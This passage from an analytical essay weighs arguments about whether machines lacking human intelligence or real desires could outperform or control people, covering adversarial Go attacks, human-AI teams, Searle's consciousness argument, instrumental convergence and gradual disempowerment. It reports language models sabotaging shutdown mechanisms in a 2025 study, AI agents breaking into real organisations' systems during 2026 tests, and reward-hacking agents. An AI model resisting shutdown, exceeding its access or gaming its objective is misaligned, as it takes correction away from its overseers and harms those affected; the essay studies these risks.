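Benchmarks measure results, so a sceptic can accept all these scores and still deny that the machine understands anything. Some experiments try to separate the two. Vafa, Chang, Rambachan and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a neural network on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems. They took the idea from the history of astronomy. Johannes Kepler found patterns that let him predict where a planet would be, and Isaac Newton later explained those patterns with a law of gravitation:

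F = G × m₁m₂ / r²

Here F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the distance doubles, the force falls to a quarter. The law explains Kepler's patterns and also applies to tides and cannonballs, which the patterns don't cover.

The network became very good at predicting a planet's next position. The researchers then trained it a little further to predict the force acting on the planet. A network that had learned something like Newton's law should have done this well, but its predictions were poor. When the researchers looked for the formula that best described the predicted forces, they got a meaningless combination of sines and cosines, and a different one for each sample of solar systems. They concluded that the network had learned rules of thumb that worked for orbits and little else.

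It makes no difference that the network hasn't learned Newton's law if someone only wants to know where the planet will be tomorrow. The network could predict this far better than a person who understood the law perfectly but had only a pencil. Not knowing the law matters when the task changes, for example from following a planet to steering a probe past it, because a person who knows the law can use it for both.

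The experiment is also limited as evidence for sceptics. The network was small by current standards and was trained only on orbits, so its failure does not show that a larger network with broader training would fail too. A scientist could presumably build a program that used Newton's law correctly in every case, and if Searle is right, that program would still understand nothing.

### Potemkin understanding

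In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Weeks, Vafa and colleagues looked for a similar gap in language models. They argue that a teacher can test a student's grasp of a concept with a few questions because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, and good questions catch the common ones. If a model can go wrong in ways that no person would, it may pass the same questions without having the ability they indicate in a student.

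The researchers chose 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. They asked seven models to define each concept and then to use it by classifying examples, producing new ones and editing them. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. When asked to fill in a missing word in a poem with that scheme, it chose one that did not rhyme. It then recognised that the word did not rhyme.

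The models gave correct definitions about 94% of the time, but they often failed to use the concepts they had defined correctly. On a scale of failure where 0 means no failures and 1 means doing no better than chance, they averaged 0.55 at classifying examples and 0.40 at both producing and editing them.

All seven models are now well out of date, and later ones may do better. The point about examinations does not depend on their scores, though, and it also applies to the results described above. When a person solves nearly every problem in FrontierMath Tier 4, an employer can safely assume that they can also teach undergraduates and spot a mistake in a simpler proof. The same inference about Astra needs separate evidence. A high score on one test therefore supports fewer conclusions about a machine than about a person, which helps Landgrebe and Smith's argument about breadth.

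The argument that machines lack human intelligence does not show that they cannot outperform people where researchers have compared results directly. In the *GDPval* study, experts judged finished work rather than answers to exam questions. If a model writes a better report than a professional does, the report is still better even if the model could not have defined the terms in it.

### How amateurs beat superhuman Go programs

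Superior results can hide a gap in a machine's ability, even in Go, the game in which Landgrebe and Smith grant that machines outperform people. Wang, Gleave, Tseng and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any human player. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though human amateurs could beat it.

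In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it. The attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then slowly surrounds the ring. A competent human player would see the danger many moves ahead, but KataGo generally does not react until it is too late to save the stones. The same trick worked against other leading Go programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, won 14 of 15 games this way.

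KataGo arguably never understood what it means for a group to be surrounded. It had learned something that gives the right answer in almost every position in normal play, where circular groups are rare. People who know what surrounding means can apply the idea to a ring of stones the first time they see one.

KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions of this kind. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean, Pelrine and colleagues (2024) tested that defence and two others: training the program repeatedly against new attackers, and using a different type of neural network. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but none stopped the new attackers that the team trained. Most of the successful new attacks were variants of the same circular trick.

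How much such a weakness matters depends on who the opponents are. Suppose a program wins 99% of its games against ordinary opponents and 3% against those who know the trick. If *q* is the share of opponents who know it, the program's overall rate of winning is:

0.99 × (1 − *q*) + 0.03 × *q*

A professional who wins 60% of games against these opponents, whether or not they know the trick, does worse than the program until about 41% of them know it. Most work, such as reading X-rays or checking tax returns, involves no opponent, so what matters is the average result over the cases that come up. But in a conflict, people can look for the weakness and then use it every time. A weakness in software is also easier to exploit repeatedly than a person's, because every copy of the program has it.

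KataGo's defeats therefore support the sceptics' view that the program lacked something human players have. Even so, it outperformed all of those players for years, as long as nobody looked for the weakness. Some sceptics expect this mixture of strengths and weaknesses. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, whom Landgrebe and Smith quote in support of their argument, predicts that AI systems will have "formidable reckoning prowess" without human-level judgement.

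### Bishop's humanity gap

People may be able to keep their advantage by supplying the judgement themselves. This idea underlies Bishop's humanity gap, the claim that a person working with an AI will always be more powerful than the same AI alone, because machines lack consciousness, understanding and mathematical insight. If the person has something the machine lacks, it seems obvious that the two together will have more than the machine alone.

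The conclusion does not follow, because a partner brings mistakes as well as abilities. When a person and a machine disagree, someone has to decide whose answer to use. Suppose the person has the last word and overrules the machine in a share *o* of cases. In those cases the person is right with frequency *h*, and the machine would have been right with frequency *m*. The change in the team's accuracy, compared with the machine alone, is:

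*o* × (*h* − *m*)

If a machine alone would get 90 of 100 cases right, a doctor who sometimes overrules it could lower or raise that score. Suppose the doctor overrules it in 20 cases, in which the machine would have been right 15 times and the doctor is right 10 times. The team then gets only 85 cases right. If the doctor instead overrules it only in the five cases where its answer looks absurd, and the machine would have been right in one of those and the doctor is right in four, the team gets 93 right. The doctor may know less than the machine overall in both versions, but the team's score depends on whether the doctor can tell when the machine is wrong.

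Human understanding could well help catch a machine's mistakes, and Bishop gives an example in which it would have. In April 2011, two automated sellers on Amazon kept raising their prices for a 1992 book about flies in response to each other, until one copy cost $23,698,655.93 plus shipping. Anybody who looked at the price would have known it was wrong. But in the same chapter, Bishop quotes a spokesman for the maker of robot sentries on the border between the two Koreas, who explained that human soldiers can fall asleep or lose concentration. In a task that requires constant attention, a human partner may miss things that the machine alone would have caught.

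A human partner can also slow a machine down. If a program trades shares in fractions of a millisecond, having a person approve each order would remove its main advantage, even if every decision was correct.

### Human-computer teams in chess

Chess has the longest record of people and computers working together. Garry Kasparov lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue computer in 1997, while he was world champion. The next year, he helped launch a form of chess in which each player could consult a computer. In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines. They finished ahead of grandmasters with computers and ahead of Hydra, a chess supercomputer that played without human help. Kasparov credited their skill in directing their computers, and concluded that an ordinary player with a good method could beat a strong machine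 working on its own.

Bishop's claim was true of chess at that time. Chess programs have since become so strong that the best human players have practically no chance against them. In correspondence chess, where the official rules let players use computers and think about a move for days, nearly all top-level games now end in draws. These draws leave very little room for a human contribution to show in the results, though they don't prove that the people contribute nothing, since a draw may be the right result when both sides play well.

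This history is a problem for Bishop's reasoning. On his view, chess programs understand nothing today, just as they understood nothing in 2005. If the team's advantage had come from the machine's lack of understanding, it should still be as large as it was then. The advantage shrank because the programs made fewer mistakes for people to correct.

### Experiments that compare teams with machines

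Chess might be a special case, so broader evidence matters more. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, each of which measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the teams did worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

The difference was −0.23 in Hedges' *g*, which measures the gap between two averages in standard deviations. If the better of the two averaged 70, with a standard deviation of 10, the team would average about 67.7. The average loss was small but unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.39 to −0.07.

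Bishop compares the team only with the machine, and the result of that comparison depended on which partner was better. Where people alone did better than the AI alone, the team tended to do better than both. In one experiment on sorting pictures of birds, for example, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 90%. Where the AI alone was better, the team did worse than the AI by about half a standard deviation on average. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 69%.

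A plausible explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the machine has made a mistake, while people who are bad at it overrule the machine when it is right. If so, people add least in tasks where machines already outperform them, and Bishop's argument depends on the gap persisting in those tasks.

The analysis has weaknesses, so it does not fully refute Bishop. It covers experiments published between 2020 and the middle of 2023, before most people had worked with a capable language model. In most of them, a person looked at the machine's advice and then made a decision. Very few let the person and the machine each do the part of the work they were better at. Results for the teams were also more favourable when the task was to create something, such as text or images, than when it was to make a decision. The teams beat people working alone by 0.64 on the same scale,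 although adding a person often did not improve on the AI's own performance.

Newer studies with language models point in a similar direction. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh, Gallo, Strong and colleagues (2025) gave 92 doctors written cases and asked how they would manage the patients. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than doctors with only their usual resources, and took about two minutes longer per case. GPT-4 alone did about as well as the doctors who used it, so their involvement did not measurably improve on its answers. The study used only written cases, so it did not test who would notice a symptom that nobody had written down.

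People who consult a language model can do much worse than the model does on its own. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne, Parsons and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and what they should do. When the models were given the full descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group who used whatever they would normally use at home. The people consulting the models often left out important details and did not always accept a correct suggestion.

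The trial shows that adding a person can make the result much worse than what the machine is capable of. It does not show that the machine could do the job without anyone, or that it would treat these people three times as well alone. In the researchers' comparison, the models received a complete and accurate description written by doctors. In real life somebody has to produce that description, and only the patient knows where it hurts.

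### What people still contribute

An example from mathematics suggests what people may still do when a machine does the hardest part. Mint's *OpenAI's unreleased Astra AI solves 10 maths problems researchers couldn't crack* reports OpenAI's claim that Astra solved ten open problems on which there had been little or no progress for at least a decade. According to OpenAI, the system produced the mathematical arguments using about $2,000 worth of computing. Researchers then used the same system to prepare the papers, checked the proofs in Lean, and took responsibility for their correctness.

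Nobody measured how the papers would have turned out without the researchers, so the case does not test Bishop's claim directly. In Epoch AI's trial on the Erdős problems, Astra did more without human help and also wrote the Lean proofs, taking 15 or 16 hours for each of the two problems it solved in the main run. But people had still made important contributions, since Erdős had posed the problems and Bloom had judged which were important enough to solve.

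People make a real contribution when they decide which results are worth having, and they may still be able to do this after they can no longer correct a machine's mistakes. But a machine outperforms people if it gets better results at a task that somebody has already chosen. If a mathematician picks an excellent problem and a machine then solves it, the machine has outperformed the mathematician at solving it.

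## Does a machine need real desires to act against people?

In all these comparisons, people chose the task and the machine only had to do it well. Some people find this reassuring because they think a machine that wants nothing will never set itself a task, least of all one that harms people, however capable it becomes. If they are right, the necessity premise holds for controlling people even though it fails for outperforming them.

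### Samuel's reply to Wiener

Arthur Samuel, then a computer expert at IBM, reasoned this way in September 1960 when he answered Wiener's warning that machines might escape human control. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote (also quoted in Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*), and "Wiener to the contrary, nothing comes out which has not been put in". He made an exception only for occasional malfunctions.

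According to the longer extract in Today in Science History, Samuel thought that a machine's apparent intentions were either intentions the programmer had specified in advance or "subsidiary intentions" that the machine derived from these by following the programmer's rules. Anyone who disagreed, he wrote, must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

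Samuel's dilemma leaves out the possibility that a machine, without magic or a will, can follow its programmer's rules to a result the programmer never foresaw. A few lines of code determine the billionth digit of pi, but the programmer does not know the digit until the program prints it. Samuel's own checkers program learned to play better than he did, although he had written every rule it followed.

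The subsidiary intentions matter most for safety. If a programmer specifies A and the machine derives B as a step towards A, the programmer may never have thought about B. Samuel found it reassuring that B can be traced back to A, but whether this is reassuring depends on what B is.

In 1981 Samuel still called Wiener's later fears "largely unjustified" and complained of people "flaying the computer for man's failings". He agreed with Wiener's earlier view that any danger came from "our own stupidities and shortcomings". But a human mistake can do great harm if a powerful enough machine carries it out.

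### Searle's argument from consciousness

Samuel denied that machines have a will without explaining what a will is. Searle's 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* ties motives to consciousness. In steps, his argument is:

1. To set out on its own to destroy people, a computer would need a real motive.
2. Only something conscious can have a real motive.
3. Computers are not conscious.
4. So no computer can set out on its own to destroy people.

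Searle had defended the third step since 1980 with the Chinese room argument. In the review he added a comparison with artificial hearts, which Ned O'Gorman quotes in The Hedgehog Review (2014). Unlike an artificial heart, a computer model of a heart pumps nothing, and Searle thought a computer could likewise model a mind without having one. He did not rule out a conscious machine of some other kind, so his reassurance applies only to computers as people now build them.

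Searle agreed that behaviour is often all that matters. If a computer can fly a plane or win at chess, he asked, "who cares if it is totally nonconscious?" He thought malice was different, because a malicious motive has to be real to be a motive at all. He could easily imagine a conscious person programming robots to kill everyone they recognised as human, and denied only that computers would do this "all by themselves".

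In *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, Levine restates the argument sympathetically. He writes that brains process information and control other systems, such as the feet, and that they also produce consciousness, desire and suffering. People have built machines that do the first job, but none that is even slightly capable of the second. He concludes that computers are no more likely than tables and chairs to rise up, and that a computer will not know or object if people rewrite its instructions to keep it subordinate.

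This is a good answer to the fear of what MIRI describes as a Hollywood plot, in which an AI acquires emotions such as pride and resentment, chafes under human control and rebels. A machine that feels nothing cannot resent anyone. But the first job Levine describes includes controlling other systems, which tables and chairs do not do, and a machine that does only that job can still affect people.

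### What plays the part of a desire

In *Does the ‘Chinese room’ argument preclude a robot uprising?*, the mathematician Olle Häggström assumes for the sake of argument that Searle is right about the Chinese room. He starts from Searle's admission that a program might duplicate a person's outward behaviour. Such a program would contain structures that function as beliefs and desires, even if it felt nothing. Häggström calls them z-beliefs and z-desires, where "z" stands for zombie.

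A person can form a new desire, such as for Manchester United to win the league or for humanity to die out. The duplicate behaves just as the person would, so it can form the corresponding z-desire and act on it. Searle must either accept this or withdraw his admission.

Häggström's more down-to-earth example is a chess program that scores positions with a formula and tunes the numbers in it by playing many fast games against versions of itself. Suppose, for illustration, that the formula adds *w* points for each rook on a file without pawns, where a pawn is worth 1 point. The tuning settles on *w* = 0.3 because versions with that value win most often. If only the c-file has no pawns, two rooks on it earn 0.6 points. The program will tend to move both rooks there unless another plan scores higher, even though no programmer ever mentioned the c-file.

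Searle can say that the program does not really want its rooks there, but they end up there anyway. Häggström calls the z prefix "utterly inconsequential". A z-desire can be called more plainly a functional goal, which is an outcome that a system's behaviour reliably steers towards, whether or not the system wants it. An observer can test for one by putting an obstacle in the way. If the opponent blocks the c-file, the program searches for another way to win, so winning is the more basic functional goal and placing the rooks is a means to it.

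A chess program can only make chess moves, so its functional goals are harmless. Häggström compares it with Bostrom's imaginary superintelligence, whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which wipes out humanity because people would get in the way. Häggström assumes that this machine has the enormous range of abilities it would need. That assumption is fair against Searle, whose argument is meant to work however capable the machine is. But Häggström's reply does not answer Landgrebe and Smith, who deny that any machine could duplicate human behaviour.

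Searle wrote that an attempt to build an artificial brain must get the inner processes right, and that otherwise the resulting behaviour is "irrelevant". Hibbard thinks that Searle "has this backwards". Searle's view makes sense if the aim is to create a mind, but for people near the machine, its behaviour is what matters. Hibbard points out that Google went to great lengths to make its self-driving cars safe, although nobody thought the cars were conscious.

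Hibbard also describes dangers that don't require malice. A machine that learns by gaining approval might change the source of that approval, for instance by modifying the people who give it. People competing with each other may be careless about these risks.

In his book, Bostrom leaves open whether a superintelligence would be conscious. He also says in a footnote that he makes no assumption about whether it would have "true intentionality", meaning thoughts that are really about something. According to MIRI, Searle mentions neither passage in his review of the book.

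Searle denied that IBM's Deep Blue literally played chess against Kasparov, because it was not conscious of playing. MIRI uses the same example to argue against him, imagining a person trapped on a giant chessboard while Deep Blue steers a robotic knight that can crush them. That person would want to know which outcomes Deep Blue tends to bring about and how good it is at doing so, and would hardly care whether it counts as a chess player.

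A lack of consciousness could protect people if it made machines worse at choosing effective actions. MIRI accepts that it might, since nobody understands what consciousness does for human planning. But showing that it does would require an argument about capability, backed by evidence about what machines can do, and Searle does not offer one.

### A badly specified objective

A machine can do harm while pursuing an objective that people gave it with good intentions. In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Searle's university, argues that the main concern is "the ability to make high-quality decisions". By quality he means how well the expected outcome scores on an objective, which a human designer presumably specified. If a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the others to extreme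 values, and people may care a great deal about one of them.

Suppose a program divides 100 units of water between a farm and a river, and its objective is the size of the harvest. If *w* is the amount of water that goes to the farm, then:

harvest = 10√*w*

The river keeps 100 − *w* units, and its fish need 30 of them to live. The program gives the farm all 100 units because that produces the largest possible harvest, 100. The river dries up and the fish die. The program does this without any desire to harm the fish, because its objective doesn't include the river. If the farm had taken only 70 units, the harvest would have been about 84 and the fish would have survived.

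The same omission would do no harm if the farm's pump could move only 50 units, since the river would keep the rest. Greater capability makes the mistake dangerous. The designer could correct it by adding 0.6 points to the objective for each unit left in the river. The program would then get its best score by leaving about 31 units there.

The example is easy to correct because the designer forgot only one thing. A machine that managed a city's economy would affect many things that people care about, and its designers would have to anticipate them or give it a way to learn about them. Russell is right to say "often", though, because a program gains nothing by changing a variable that doesn't affect its objective, such as the colour of the pump.

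Russell compares the problem to the genie in the lamp, where "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In his comparison, the genie is dangerous because it obeys literally, not because it has magic or a will. The comparison can therefore apply to machines even though Samuel was right that they have no magic and, perhaps, no will.

### Why different goals favour the same means

Russell adds that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep existing and to acquire resources, because both help it succeed at its assigned task. Bostrom calls the general idea instrumental convergence. He argues that some things would help an agent "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them (quoted in Thorstad 2026, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*).

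Staying switched on is the simplest case. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes Russell's line "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". Suppose a machine that keeps running will complete its task with probability *p*, and there is a 20% chance that someone will switch it off first. Its chance of success is 0.8*p*. If it can disable the switch without hindering the task, doing so raises that chance to *p*, an increase of a quarter. The calculation is the same for fetching coffee and for designing a bridge. The result changes only if the machine's objective also gives weight to letting people switch it off.

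Alexander Turner and colleagues developed a mathematical version of the argument in 2021. Thorstad describes it as showing that, in some sense, most objectives favour keeping options open. Suppose a machine can reach one outcome if it is switched off and three others if it stays on. If it ranked the four at random, it would put one of those three first in 75% of cases. If staying on left 99 outcomes within reach, the figure would be 99%. However, engineers do not choose objectives at random, so these percentages are weak evidence about the machines they will build.

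A machine could also seek resources because they help it reach some other goal. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. In many situations, it would have a reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and remove threats to itself. Pinker objects to such stories because "being smart is not the same as wanting something". MIRI agrees with him, but points out that unrelated final goals can call for the same means. For example, more computers and energy would help a machine calculate pi or count grains of sand.

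### From useful power to dangerous power

Thorstad objects to inferring what a machine will do from what would help it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. In the river example, this corresponds to an objective that takes the fish into account.

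He adds that pursuing some power is very different from pursuing enough to disempower humanity permanently. Most people want to be paid, but few would rob a bank, and hardly anyone seeks total control of the world. To seek that much power, an AI would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or value something else so much that it outweighed everything. Merely imperfect goals would not be enough. For example, an AI that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would be misaligned, meaning that its goals differed from what people want, but it would hardly be a threat.

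Researchers have found many cases of machines pursuing the wrong thing. Thorstad cites one in which an agent that was rewarded for minimising the number of visibly dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. He replies that many such examples come from very simple systems, and that none involves an error nearly as severe as a catastrophe would require. Language models understand a good deal about what people mean. Russell imagined a superintelligence that gives everyone tumours because this is the fastest way to test cures for cancer. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an old model by 2026, whether it would do this if its only aim were to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

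This is only weak evidence about what a capable system would do during a long task. A model can give the right answer in a conversation and still act differently when something blocks its objective. Thorstad himself notes that a system with dangerous goals would have a reason to hide them. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* adds that if developers penalise the power-seeking they notice, training may reward power-seeking that they miss.

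Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a position between the two. He finds some truth in instrumental convergence but thinks it may predict little, because ranking an agent's options by power sometimes requires knowing its final goals. He thinks it predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. If so, Thorstad's criticism is least reassuring about the machines that people have most reason to worry about.

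Even if Thorstad is entirely right, his criticism doesn't support Searle. Thorstad stays out of the bank because of his other values, but if a machine cannot have real malice because it is not conscious, it cannot have real scruples either. It may have functional scruples, as GPT-4o perhaps does, and these could keep people safe even if it felt nothing. Safety then depends on which functional goals a machine has and how strong they are.

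### Functional goals in current systems

Current AI systems steer towards outcomes and change their plans when something gets in the way. GPT-6 Astra did this in the ARC-AGI-3 games, even though it had to work out each game's goal itself.

In the 2025 study *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish gave models a simple task and warned them that a shutdown might interrupt it. Several leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to finish the task. Some did so even when instructed not to interfere with it. In one condition, the sabotage rate reached 97%.

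This looks like Russell's coffee machine, but the results depended heavily on how the researchers worded the instructions. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued that the instructions in an earlier version of the experiment were ambiguous. When they told the models clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority over the task, the resistance disappeared in their tests. The models seem to have had a functional goal of finishing the task but no fixed goal of surviving. This is somewhat reassuring, but only if whoever writes the instructions makes that priority clear.

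During tests in 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the systems of real organisations without authorisation, as both companies have acknowledged. A breached organisation has to deal with the breach whether or not the agents wanted anything.

### Are borrowed goals less dangerous?

A defender of Samuel and Searle can argue from biology instead of consciousness. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that only living things have goals of their own. A living cell makes its own proteins and membranes and maintains the conditions in which they work. Its most basic goal, which nobody gave it, is to go on existing. A bacterium that swims towards food is acting on its own behalf, although it has no thoughts or intentions.

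An algorithm, by contrast, gets its objective, data and computing environment from people. Jaeger concludes that it "always acts on behalf of an agent, or it does not act at all". He applies this to language models too, because people set them the task, however abstract, of completing text. He considers it almost infinitely unlikely that they will ever achieve real agency, and he wants public debate to focus on the dangers of existing, narrow AI.

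This argument is better than Searle's because the difference it describes could affect behaviour. An organism's other goals come from its need to stay alive. Staying on would be useful to a machine only while it served a task that someone had set. A machine with no task left would have no reason to resist being switched off, and neither would one whose task included accepting a shutdown. The results from Google DeepMind are consistent with this argument.

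Jaeger grants that algorithms can have purposes, choose between tasks without direct human intervention, and outdo people at particular cognitive tasks, but he denies that the purposes are the machine's own. A guided missile also gets its target from the crew that fires it, and it is no less dangerous to the people at the target as a result. The killer robots that Searle found easy to imagine would also be carrying out somebody else's goal.

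One clear advantage of a goal that people give a machine is that engineers may be able to rewrite it, which they can't do with a bacterium's drive to stay alive. But people can correct only the goals they know about. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. In places with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests, though nobody had given it that goal. Jaeger could answer that the goal still came from outside, because people designed the training. He would be right, but the researchers still had to discover the goal before they could correct it.

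Subsidiary goals create the same difficulty, and some, such as disabling a switch, would also make the original goal harder to take back. In the river example, a farmer who sees the water falling can change the program's objective. If nobody looks until the river is dry, the fish die even though the objective came from the farmer.

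## Can a machine less intelligent than people still control them?

The farmer whose program drained the river has lost the fish permanently, but he still controls the water because he can change the program's objective or switch off the pump. The program has harmed him without controlling him. To control people, a machine would have to decide what happens to them in a way they could not in practice reverse. A single irreversible injury is not enough, because then every fatal accident with a machine would count as control.

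Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make a similar distinction for humanity as a whole. They define permanent disempowerment as people losing their influence over the direction of civilisation, with no realistic way of regaining it. This could happen while people stay alive and prosperous, whereas the survivors of a terrible disaster might still be able to rebuild and govern themselves.

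The necessity premise is that only something with human intelligence could control people. It is false if a machine that lacks human intelligence, and does worse than people at most things, could gain control in even one way. Such a machine might act too fast for people to respond, make decisions that people hand to it, or persuade people to help it.

### Acting too fast for people to respond

Wiener thought a machine could escape people's control without being more intelligent than they are. He wrote in 1960 that machines act far faster and more precisely than people over a limited range of tasks, so they often outperform people without surpassing their intelligence. People may understand what a machine did only long after it has finished. In theory they can always criticise and correct it, but the criticism may come too late to matter, as when a driver sees a wall too late to brake. Wiener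 gave this warning even though he expected the brain to remain better than any machine at some level "for a long time at least".

His reasoning amounts to a comparison of times. People can prevent a harm only if

*t*(notice) + *t*(understand) + *t*(act) < *t*(harm)

where the left side is the time they need to notice a problem, work out what is happening and do something about it, and the right side is the time until the damage is done. The machine's intelligence does not appear in the comparison. A faster machine shortens the right side, and one that is hard to follow lengthens the left.

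Wiener stressed that people need to notice when a machine should be stopped. He compared people in charge of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he does not feel where his limbs are. An off switch is little use to people who don't know when to press it. In another of his examples, a bottle factory runs a program that maximises production, and unsold bottles bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Suppose the factory makes 10,000 more bottles a day than it sells. With the same machine, an owner who checks the stock every 180 days could find 1.8 million unsold bottles, while one who checks every week would find at most 70,000.

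The machine in the bottle factory harmed its owner but did not control him, because he could have stopped it on any day he chose to look. Speed leads to control only if people cannot step in even when they are looking. Wiener's example was nuclear war. He thought a learning machine might one day decide when to launch missiles, and that its makers would have to train it on war games because humanity would probably not survive enough real nuclear wars to train it. If the rules of the game did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the nation. For a few minutes it would control whether millions of people lived, although it might be good at nothing except a war game. It would have this power only because people had connected it to the missiles.

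### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Financial markets already run faster than people can follow. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered in about half an hour. Staff of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the events in a report released on 30 September (listed by the CFTC as *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*).

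At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, which are agreements to trade at a later date, on the S&P 500 share index. They were worth about $4.1 billion. The program followed a simple rule:

contracts to sell this minute = 0.09 × contracts traded in the previous minute

The selling program took no account of the price or of how quickly it was selling. Its rule would have been sensible if heavy trading always meant plenty of buyers, but that afternoon it did not. Fast trading programs bought many of the contracts and resold them, largely to each other, and each resale added to the volume. If the market had traded 100,000 contracts in one minute, the selling program's target for the next would be 9,000. If the fast programs then doubled the volume by passing contracts back and forth, the target would rise to 18,000, even though no new buyer had arrived.

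Between 2:41 and 2:44 the price of the contract fell by about 3%. In 14 seconds shortly after 2:45, the fast programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their own holdings. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Some of the pressure to sell eased and buyers came back. When trading resumed at 2:45:33 the price steadied and soon began to rise, although the selling program kept running until about 2:51. The whole sale took about 20 minutes, while the same company had once needed more than five hours to sell as many contracts in the previous twelve months.

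The pause ended the fall in the futures market but not the disorder in individual shares. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40. Some shares sold for a penny or less and others for $100,000. After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel these trades.

The selling program may not have been the only cause. US authorities later prosecuted a British trader, Navinder Sarao, who placed large orders that day intending to cancel them. But nobody has suggested that any of the programs involved had anything close to human intelligence. For several minutes they drove prices that affected millions of savers, and no person could have judged the situation and halted trading within the seconds that mattered.

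The crash did harm, but the programs did not take control from people. Although people were slower than the programs during the crash, a safeguard they had designed in advance stopped the fall. They then cancelled the worst trades and investigated the causes. A joint advisory committee held public meetings and, according to CFTC (2011), prepared recommendations for new trading rules by the following February.

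The remedy works only against failures that designers have imagined, and only in processes that can stop. A futures exchange loses almost nothing by closing for five seconds, but an aircraft cannot pause in mid-air. People might also exploit such a weakness deliberately. The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) asks what would stop a hostile country from spending $10 billion to disrupt the markets, if a $4.1 billion sale could cause so much chaos. In that case people would be using the machines as a weapon, a danger Landgrebe and Smith have never denied.

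### Handing over decisions

People could also lose control slowly, with years to notice it happening. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people might give up their influence one sensible decision at a time, without any machine trying to take it from them.

"Gradual Disempowerment" gives two reasons why economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well today. The first is that people deliberately steer these systems by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The more important reason, according to the paper, is that none of these systems can run without people. Employers need workers, so workers have money, and the economy makes what they want to buy. In the United States, wages and salaries account for about 60% of national output and consumer spending for about 70%. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve as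 soldiers, and officials and soldiers can refuse orders.

If machines did most of this work, both kinds of influence would weaken. A strike does not threaten a company that has no staff. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to "rentier states", which rely on income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to their people.

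Competition would keep the process going. Suppose two freight companies can each deliver a load for $100 using an AI system, and having a person approve every decision adds $5. If only one company keeps the approvals, customers choose the cheaper one, so the careful company has to drop them or lose its business. The freight industry ends up with nobody overseeing it, even though neither company wanted that. Meanwhile, people stop training for work they expect machines to take, so fewer people are able to resume it later.

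Trying to fix one part of the problem can make another worse. A government could prevent poverty by taxing the profits of AI and paying everyone an income. But it would then no longer need revenue from its citizens, who would depend on it for their living. In the milder outcome, people are richer than ever but have almost no say in what happens, so they lose control without any obvious harm. In the worse one, they can no longer afford land, energy or food because machines put these to more profitable use.

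The scenario does not require a single superior machine, a sudden leap in ability or a plot, so the steps in Landgrebe and Smith's argument about one AI pursuing complex goals with human help do not apply to it. Their deeper claim about what machines can do still applies, because Kulveit and colleagues assume that machines will become more competitive than people in almost every role in society. Machines that could do this collectively would come close to meeting the results-based definition of AGI, even if none did so alone. Someone convinced that machines will always fail at open-ended work can therefore reject the full scenario.

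People could lose some of their control even if machines were much less capable. Oil has no capabilities, yet oil money has made some governments less dependent on their citizens. The rulers of an oil state are still people, though, so if AI revenue had the same effect, a few people might end up controlling the rest. Machines would be in control only if the rulers, too, were unable to change course.

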